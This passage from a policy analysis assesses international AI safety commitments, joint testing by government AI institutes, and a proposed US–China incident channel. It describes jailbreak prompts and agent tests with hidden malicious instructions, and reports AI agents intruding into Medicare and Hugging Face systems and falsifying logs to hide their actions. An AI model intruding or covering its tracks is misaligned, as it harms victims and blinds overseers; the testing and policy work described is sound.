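But the old pledge applied to a developer whose model had become dangerous by the developer's own standards. If that developer's yearly risk had risen from 1% to 10%, the combined risk would be 21.1%, and a pause would lower it to 12.3% even if no other developer stopped.

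The condition also works badly if everyone adopts it. If three developers have equally capable models and each promises to pause only when it is well ahead, all three can keep their promises without ever pausing. A promise to pause if the other two do would give each developer a reason to persuade the others. Mengesha discusses a related provision, under which Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He wants to see more open, conditional rules of this kind, but points out that this one relaxes a commitment and does nothing to limit the damage.

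A sensible evaluator would score companies against the text in force when they made the promise to governments, and would list each later change separately, with the company's reasons and a judgement of whether the new text requires more or less. Anthropic would then get credit for announcing its change, but the record would also show that the change weakened its promise. Somebody would have to keep the old versions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of them later than the February rewrite, so an evaluator who checked once a year could easily use the wrong one.

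### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7's code of conduct for developers dates from October 2023 and lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release and reporting their limitations. It is broader than the Seoul commitments but less demanding, since it doesn't ask companies to set a threshold at which they would stop. The OECD runs the accompanying reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire for companies. When the G7 launched the framework in early 2025, MLex described a broad set of reporting tasks that included copyright, data and privacy.

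Companies fill in the questionnaire themselves, and no outsider has to confirm their answers. The G7 leaders had promised a way of monitoring whether developers follow the code, but self-reporting is a weak form of monitoring. A careful company that admits to gaps in its testing may look worse than a careless one that presents itself well. If a company never answers, there is no evidence from the questionnaire of whether it follows the code.

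The answers still have some use. If a company publishes a specific claim, such as that a named outside group tested a model before release, that group can confirm or deny it. If the questions stay the same each year, readers can also see what a company has stopped saying. The number of companies that answered is the easiest figure to find but the least informative, so an evaluator should also report how many of the answers are specific enough to be proved wrong, and how many of those someone else has confirmed.

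### The Paris commitments of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency said that the declaration brought together company commitments to a coordinated international response for the first time. That claim is hard to reconcile with the commitments companies had already made at Seoul, unless the presidency meant that companies and heads of government had signed the same text for the first time.

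Governments have published copies of the 2026 Paris declaration that differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omits Sakana AI. The French and Dutch copies call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian copy leaves out verification.

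The table sorts the main promises by how easily anyone could check them.

| Promise | Made by | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | All signatories | Yes, but there is no deadline |
| Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Governments | Yes |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Partly. The text doesn't say to whom |
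| Have mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Only if companies demonstrate them |
| Support independent evaluation where appropriate | Developers | Hardly |
| Work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | Hardly |
| Explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents would help | All signatories | Hardly |

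Developers promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can keep the promise by carrying on as before.

The shutdown promise is the most valuable. It covers training and internal use, including the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face breach. An independent evaluator could test it by asking the company, without warning, to stop a running system, then recording how long that took and whether any part kept running. The promise applies only to operations the developer controls, so it doesn't help with models whose weights people have already downloaded. The declaration merely acknowledges the danger that people will remove the safeguards from such models.

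Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Companies that sign it promise to be able to switch a model off, but it sets no shared limits on risk. It also doesn't repeat the promise made in Seoul not to deploy a model if the company can't keep its risks below the company's thresholds.

Five of the nine companies on the Dutch list had also signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google and Meta, which have both published frameworks, did not sign in Paris. Neither did China or the United States, although Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

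As with the G7 promises, a record of what the nine companies were doing before 9 November would help later evaluators. It should cover who was testing the companies' models and which companies could stop a training run at short notice.

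## Does joint research and testing produce results that governments use?

Government testers are among the few outsiders who can check what companies report about their own models. But governments that test alone repeat each other's work, and if their methods differ, they can reach different conclusions about the same model. The network of AI safety institutes is meant to help with both problems.

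### The network

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its ten members first met in San Francisco that November. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the founding statement set no specific goals. It only listed things members "may" do together, such as coordinating research, sharing information and developing tests. CSIS urged the members to agree on deliverables and deadlines, since working together takes staff time and possibly money.

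The network's name has not included the word "safety" since its members met in San Diego in December 2025. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that Britain became the network's coordinator. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still takes part, but China is not a member. CAISI (2026) says it aims to advocate for US interests and for international approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science".

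### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The last had two separate parts.

| Exercise | What the members tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Included tests in several languages, among them Swahili and Yoruba | The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan each repeated one language |
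| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models, in nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Britain, Australia and the EU |

The main lesson of the early exercises was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes" (UK AI Security Institute, *International joint testing exercise*). Two governments can therefore test the same model honestly and get different results.

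*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. The institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts. Some asked for help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement. Others were "jailbreaks", which are written to bypass a model's safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgements.

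Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Averaged across languages, the human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. They disagreed with the automated judge on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, an Indian language. Many disagreements were about answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a professional. The automated judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human annotator thought so much detail encouraged the test.

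Some prompts also meant different things in different countries. The Canadian institute pointed out that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about infringing it no longer tested anything there. A government that relied on another country's results would have to check for problems like this.

The third exercise tested agents. In one kind of task, an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user about it. In other tasks, the user asked outright for help with fraud, or a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

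In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The highest rates in the earlier conversational exercise were about 99%, but it used different models and topics, so UK AISI treats the comparison only as a hint that agents are harder to make safe. The two automated judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient.

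UK AISI says the dataset has about 1,500 tasks. However, the sources listed in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) add up to only 158 different tasks, which the institutes translated into eight other languages. If those 158 are treated as a random sample, a 40% pass rate for one model in one language has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way. English's small overall lead could easily be due to chance.

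In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two public benchmarks with the same settings, and then each varied something. Making the answers more random lowered one model's scores but barely affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process made almost no difference. The models ran into faults in the test's virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low. This kind of error is dangerous in a hacking test because a government might underestimate what a model can do.

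### Who can repeat a test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of what each institute did in the three exercises. The leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Eight of the ten members ran models at least once. The other two, Kenya and Canada, have no documented case of doing so.

Kenya's contribution grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its institute annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models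 and to lead part of each exercise.

Public records don't show whether Kenya and Canada were unable to run the models or had agreed to do other work. Canada is rich, so a lack of money alone doesn't explain why the two countries didn't run them. The distinction between contributing to a test and running one is important for measurement, because an institute that annotates answers has helped but can't by itself confirm another institute's result.

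### What the network produced in 2026

Adan and colleagues found no network exercise published after the third. The detailed papers on the second and third exercises appeared in January 2026, so a count of publications by year would list tests from 2025 under 2026.

After the third exercise suggested that agents struggle with sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, two members, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, ran a new test together. They gave agents 12 routine office tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, and looked for five kinds of leak. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) presents the work partly as a way for the two institutes to share expertise. The new test is modest evidence that joint testing can shape what institutes do next.

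The network's main product of the year was its first guidance on best practice, which members completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as covering how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model to perform as well as it can, and keep proper logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers only existing automated evaluations, mostly tests of capability. Its intended readers are outside evaluators, many of them new to the work.

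The guidance builds on a document by CAISI's parent agency, which CAISI had put out for public comment until the end of March 2026. CAISI also said that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of its own efforts. The American recommendations would probably have existed without the network. The network may have added the agreement of nine other members, who might otherwise have written their own incompatible documents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) made the guidance available in Australia in July. Its publication is still an output, and an outcome would be a change in how Australian evaluators test.

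### From meetings to decisions

Five indicators, from weakest to strongest, help to place the network's work.

| Indicator | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institutes meet | Yes, including in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul |
| They publish a shared method | Yes, in July 2026 |
| A second institute reproduces a result | Partly. Institutes repeated some tests in 2025 |
| A government accepts another's result instead of running its own test | No known case |
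| A joint result changes a release or a rule | No known case |

The evidence is incomplete. The best example of reproduction is from the second exercise, when Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones with almost the same settings. But Vij and colleagues don't say, in their summary or their lessons on method, how closely the results matched. A useful report would give the share of prompts on which both institutes reached the same verdict. In the third exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's English annotations. That tests whether people judge the same answers the same way, but not whether a model would give those answers again.

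The two exercises of 2025 couldn't have led directly to a decision about a particular model, because their published results don't identify which model got which score. In the third exercise the institutes didn't name the models at all, with good reason, since they wanted to improve their methods rather than judge products.

To accept each other's test results, governments would need more agreement than the institutes have reached. Suppose that two governments require agents to behave safely in at least 60% of tasks. In one country, human annotators judge that an agent behaved safely in 40% of tasks. The other country examines the same work with an automated judge that disagrees with the annotators on 23% of tasks, always because it is too lenient. It reports 63%, so the agent is acceptable only in the second country. Real automated judges make mistakes in both directions, so the gap would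 usually be smaller, but neither government could sensibly accept the other's score without knowing how it was produced. At San Diego, members and their guests agreed that outside evaluators might benefit from report templates, but UK AISI noted that they could not agree on how flexible the templates should be.

The public record may also miss some of the most useful cooperation. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, which was much closer to a real decision than any of the network's exercises. A government might rely on an ally's confidential results without announcing it. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute generally favours openness but would withhold details of tests on biological or cyber weapons. A government would want those results most before a model's release.

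France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. The network could apply this advice by having each government state, before the next joint exercise, whether it would accept the result in place of its own test, and under what conditions. Even a refusal would be useful, because it would show what the exercise lacked.

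### Shared scientific reports

Governments can also use joint research that involves no testing. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government started, summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The interim version of May 2024 was a joint effort by 30 countries, including the United States and China, together with the EU and the UN (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Full editions followed in 2025 and 2026. The UN's scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.

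A government that nominates an expert or supports a report hasn't promised to act on the report's findings. Broad authorship is still an achievement, because American and Chinese officials seldom agree on a text about AI.

Citations are somewhat better evidence. Adan and colleagues cite the 2025 edition when arguing that independent evaluation is essential, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it on verification. Two of Bucknall's co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, also helped write the 2025 edition, and an evaluator should discount such self-citations. Tanner and colleagues' analysis of the summits already includes the UN panel's estimate of how computing power is divided between countries, and delegates in Geneva discussed the panel's findings.

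These signs show that governments noticed the work, but not that they used it. To show that a report affected policy, one would need a ministry's published reasons for a rule to rely on one of the report's findings. One would also need some evidence that the ministry hadn't already made up its mind, since governments quote scientists to justify decisions as well as to reach them. The UN panel's effect will be especially hard to trace because it makes no recommendations that governments could later be shown to have followed. The panel might still matter if negotiators stopped arguing about the facts, which one could check by comparing what delegations claimed about AI's risks before and after July 2026.

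Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments could put political pressure on such reports to serve national interests. More governments might then endorse a less informative report.

### Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers

Researchers can cooperate even when their governments don't, and co-authorship is one way to measure this. Studies usually count the papers with authors from organisations in two countries. By this measure, American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent partner of American researchers, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-authors.

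These figures come from Bucknall and colleagues, who left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Their series ends before the Bletchley summit, so it can't show whether the summits and dialogues since then increased scientific cooperation. It does show that there was already much cooperation before them, so an analyst who finds many joint papers in 2026 can't assume diplomacy produced them.

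The measure has other flaws. A paper with American, British and Chinese authors counts once for Britain and once for China, so adding up the countries overstates the total. Trends also depend on whether the measure is the number of joint papers or their share of all papers. If American researchers publish 100 safety papers in one year, 10 of them with Chinese colleagues, and 500 papers a few years later, 30 of them joint, the number of joint papers has tripled but their share has fallen from 10% to 6%. The count also depends on where people work. If a researcher moves from Beijing to Boston, their papers with a co-author in the United States may no longer count as joint, even if the two keep writing together.

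A joint paper isn't necessarily good for safety. Microsoft set up a research centre in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a way of building much deeper neural networks. This research greatly advanced what AI could do, but it would be odd to count it as cooperation on AI safety.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues propose four questions to ask before rivals work together on AI safety. Could the work make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways? Could it help the rival catch up? Could it expose other sensitive information? And could it give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software?

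They apply these questions to four areas of research and judge two of them, verification and shared protocols, to be less risky.

| Area | Why sharing might be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | It can confirm claims without making models more capable | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security; a rival builds in a way to cheat |
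| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | Countries push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers or testing software | Basic testing software reveals little | A rival uses the computers for its own weapons research, or tampers with them |
| Evaluations, such as tests for dangerous abilities | Tests for bias or false statements reveal little | Methods for getting the most out of a model also make it more useful |

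Evaluations can help people make models more capable or more dangerous, and this risk is easy to underestimate. Testers looking for a dangerous ability try to get the model's best possible performance, and the same techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later put that instruction into some of their products. A good test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress towards it.

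Rival governments have safely shared technical information before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the Americans could explain the early devices without revealing anything important about their bombs.

The four ratings are expert judgements of risk. Bucknall and colleagues didn't compare the benefits, so cooperation in an area can be safe but have little value. Verification is probably very valuable, because governments can't rely on an agreement to limit AI training if they can't check whether others are following it. The value of protocols varies more. A shared definition of an incident would help governments compare their records, while a very general statement of good practice might change nothing.

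It would therefore be harder to include China in joint testing than in drafting common definitions. The World Internet Conference team, co-led from Beijing, wants countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. Exercises like the network's would be a fairly safe place to start because they relied largely on public benchmarks and simulated tools. But this also limits what a government can learn from them about the newest and most dangerous models, and it would be most reluctant to share more informative tests with a rival.

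An evaluator counting joint papers or tests should record the subject of each one. Ten American-Chinese papers on how to confirm the size of a training run could help the two governments check each other's promises. A count of co-authored papers would give the same weight to ten papers on making a model better at designing viruses, which might make both countries less safe.

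## Would governments warn each other of a serious AI incident in time?

Even careful testers will miss some dangerous behaviour, so governments will need to hear about failures quickly. If an AI agent built in one country breaks into a computer system in another, an evaluator can ask when it happened, when somebody noticed and when the affected government heard. Because the answers are dates, incident warning is one of the few parts of cooperation on AI safety that can be measured directly.

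### What to measure

Before an emergency, an evaluator can check whether a warning channel has staff, a trigger and a record of drills. The channel is staffed if someone at each end answers at any hour and knows whom to alert. The trigger is a written description of the events that oblige a government to call. In a drill, one side sends a test message or a report of a fictional emergency, and both sides record how long a useful reply took.

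After a real incident, the evaluator can find out whether anybody used the channel, and how long the warning took:

total delay = time from event to detection + time from detection to notice

Detection and notice need separate figures because different people control them. Detection depends on the developer's monitoring and the victim's security staff, while notice depends on somebody deciding to report the incident. If a developer has to inform its own government, which then informs the foreign one, the warning can be held up at either step.

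The acceptable total delay depends on the danger. A warning that arrives after a week may still be useful if an AI agent has copied some records and the owner can change the passwords, but even a day is too long if the agent is shutting down a hospital's computers.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The table splits the delay into the time before and after OpenAI learned of the event, using 1 and 31 August as the earliest and latest possible dates of discovery.

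| Part of the delay | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 44 days | 74 days |
| Detection to notice | 40 days | 10 days |
| Total | 84 days | 84 days |

An international rule requiring notice within a day of detection would have shortened only the delay after detection. The Australian government would still have heard about the intrusion 45 to 75 days after it happened, because at least half of the total delay came before OpenAI detected it.

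Such a rule would also give companies a reason to claim that they detected an incident late. The clock could start with an automatic alert, an engineer's first suspicion or the end of an internal investigation, and these may be weeks apart. The earliest alert is the best choice, but somebody outside the company has to be able to see the records, and even those may be unreliable. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

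Governments might still help each other detect incidents sooner by sharing what they learn from other incidents. By 20 July OpenAI had worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If foreign governments had received a description of the agents' methods and traces the next day, Australian officials could have started searching their systems 33 days after the Medicare intrusion, rather than waiting for OpenAI to tell them on day 84. They might have found nothing, but sending a description takes very little effort.

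A communication line between governments would not have been enough, because a company held the information. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the United States and China would both need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two countries could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

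One case can't show what delay is typical. The average delay across all known cases would probably be too low, because incidents that nobody has noticed have no detection date and can't be included.

### How Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel

The United States and Australia are allies, so the Australian government had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States. The same silence would be more dangerous between the United States and China.

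The United States and China held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023. When they met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

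Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found little interest. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments with its unusual ability to break into computer systems, and American officials then began exploring an emergency channel.

In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Leaving them out was probably wise after what happened in Switzerland. Within a week, the White House and the Chinese government had both announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents.

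Progress was slow after that. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel was still not working days later. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, and China threatened countermeasures.

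Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that it was unclear what this would cover or how it would work. This is weaker than the September wording, which was that they had agreed to establish a channel, though the change in wording may have come from the newspaper rather than the governments.

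The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was a change of tone, because in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

### What each government says they agreed

Comparing the two governments' accounts is a cheap check on whether they have the same agreement in mind.

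| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it, and have already held a first session |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September) | They agreed to establish it | They agreed to establish it |
| Human control (November) | Humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and AI should not act alone in major military actions | AI should always remain under human control |
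| Source of the November account | Bessent, on television | The official readout |

The September texts describe the same channel but don't define what counts as an incident. They differ on when the dialogue began. In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Chinese commerce ministry says Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during the trade talks of 20–23 September. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that, according to the American administration, the first talks are scheduled for November. An evaluator counting sessions would therefore get a different total from each article.

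It is also unclear whether the November session took place. The White House promised a "next exchange". *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) interprets this as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the session was part of an hour in which the leaders also discussed trade and Taiwan.

The American and Chinese accounts differ more on military AI. Rediff (2026) reports that Bessent claimed an agreement on military decisions, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A drone that selects its own targets while an officer watches and can switch it off might satisfy the Chinese wording but not Bessent's. The White House had not published its own readout by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

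Governments would still need a warning channel even if they clearly promised human control. Such a promise could make the channel more important, because a government that had been told that humans always make the decisions might find it harder to believe that an AI attack on its networks was an accident.

### What the nuclear hotline fixed in advance

American and Soviet leaders struggled to exchange messages quickly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened that August. It was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, so that leaders could read a translation and think before replying.

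The memorandum and its annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio route through Tangier, and the equipment each side would give the other. Each government promised to keep its end of the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. However, the two sides did not define an emergency. They did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of events such as an unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

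Operators have tested the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour, taking turns to send passages of text from each end. Regular tests quickly reveal physical faults, such as the break caused when a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable, but they did not reveal a problem with who received the messages. Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, recalled learning that the line ended in the Pentagon when the Soviet premier first used it in a crisis, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. McNamara had to have it connected to the White House.

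The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times who would sit at each end of the channel. The answer matters partly because a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt a channel run by trade officials when the two governments most need it. China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue within the trade consultations led by He and Bessent, though the channel may be run elsewhere. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A working channel would therefore need engineers who can tell what an agent is doing and a tested way to get their message to a president.

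In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, CBS News reported. They will have to decide which line to use when nobody knows whether an intrusion is an accident or an attack. Having two lines gives them a backup, but the lines could carry contradictory messages.

### What governments must report about nuclear accidents

The Soviet government took almost three days to announce the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and did so only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention on early notification. If radioactive material from an accident has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety there, a party must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It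 must report details including the time, place, likely cause and weather. Every party must keep a contact point available around the clock.

The IAEA runs exercises at several levels of difficulty. The simplest ones check whether contact points respond, and the largest, held every few years, simulate a severe accident. Governments practise much less for AI emergencies. Only 7 of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment reached its top two tiers for notification and exercises.

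The convention has had failures too. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The convention's threshold also leaves room for judgement, which gives a government that would rather stay silent a legal excuse. In this case, a government could have argued that the release fell below the threshold because the levels measured in Europe were harmless.

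Governments can probably hide an AI incident more easily than a radioactive leak. Monitoring stations could detect the ruthenium without anyone's permission. An AI agent's activity on a foreign server may look like ordinary hacking, and the evidence of who built the agent may exist only in the developer's records.

The IAEA also has a scale for describing nuclear events to the public, from 0 (no safety significance) to 7 (a major accident). Each country rates its own events, and the first ratings can be badly wrong. Japanese officials initially rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 after a month. A government that waited for an accurate rating would have warned its neighbours far too late. Under the notification convention, a government is instead supposed to report what it knows at the time and send updates later.

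There is no agreed scale or threshold for serious AI incidents, and the experts VOA interviewed differ on which incidents would qualify. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent did to China what the OpenAI agent did to Medicare, the incident would immediately meet Triolo's threshold but might never cause the kind of harm Chan describes.

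A low threshold for warning other governments would produce more false alarms, which officials may start to ignore, but a high one could delay the warning until serious harm has occurred, such as a hospital shutting down. Governments could use both, sending a routine written notice of any unauthorised access and calling urgently about serious harm or the risk of it. They would need to record the notices and calls separately, since a rise in routine notices might only mean that companies had become better at detecting intrusions.

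### Scoring the American-Chinese channel

| Measure | US–China AI channel, late November 2026 | Moscow–Washington hotline | IAEA notification convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | None announced | Operators at both ends | Contact points available around the clock |
| Trigger | "Serious incidents", not publicly defined | None in 1963; specific nuclear events from 1971 | A release that could affect safety in another country |
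| Event to detection | No known arrangement | Outside its purpose | Foreign monitors can detect some releases |
| Detection to notice | No published deadline | "Immediately" for the events listed in 1971 | "Forthwith" |
| Drills | None reported | Hourly test messages | Regular exercises at several levels |
| Use in a real case | None reported | Several crises, starting in 1967 | Mixed; nobody reported the 2017 release |

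The channel does badly on every measure, though it is only two months old. Its most developed feature is the trigger for using it, which is an undefined phrase. The governments may have agreed on more than they have announced. Senior officials could also warn each other directly, but that depends on particular people being in office, reachable and on good terms.

The easiest way to improve the score would be for each government to send the other a test message every day at a random hour. Neither would have to reveal anything about its models. If both got a reply within an hour on each of the first 30 days, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. After a full year of replies within an hour, the upper limit would be about 0.8%.

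Test messages can't show whether a government would answer in a real dispute. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such calls. A post by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, makes a related point in its title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The two governments could build that habit by notifying each other of real but minor incidents, which would also show how willing each is to admit a failure.

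Trump told Fox News that Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A joint text from that meeting could name the office in each government that would handle warnings, define a serious incident and set a date for the first drill.

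## Can a fall in risk be observed?

Signatures, compliance scores and warning times describe what governments and companies do. They don't measure impact, meaning whether AI has become less dangerous. The obvious place to look for that is the record of harm AI has already caused.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, one of two public databases that cover AI incidents worldwide, opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for it to be included. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The editors' checks make the records more reliable, but the database over-represents incidents that were covered in English-language media or attracted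 a lot of attention.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models pick out the events in which AI led to harm ("incidents") or plausibly could ("hazards"). On 12 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly 1,300 more than in mid-September. The totals are not very stable, though. Another OECD page listed 17,048, which is 581 fewer than the mid-September total, even though its newest entry was two days more recent.

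Both counts are rising, but they depend on who is looking. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May to July 2026. Going by the entry numbers in earlier roundups, the editors added 101 to 109 in each of the previous three quarters. At least 15 of the 148 are about Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around its election and then searched local coverage for earlier cases. Those 15 account for more than a third of the increase on the previous quarter. Some other entries are about old events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

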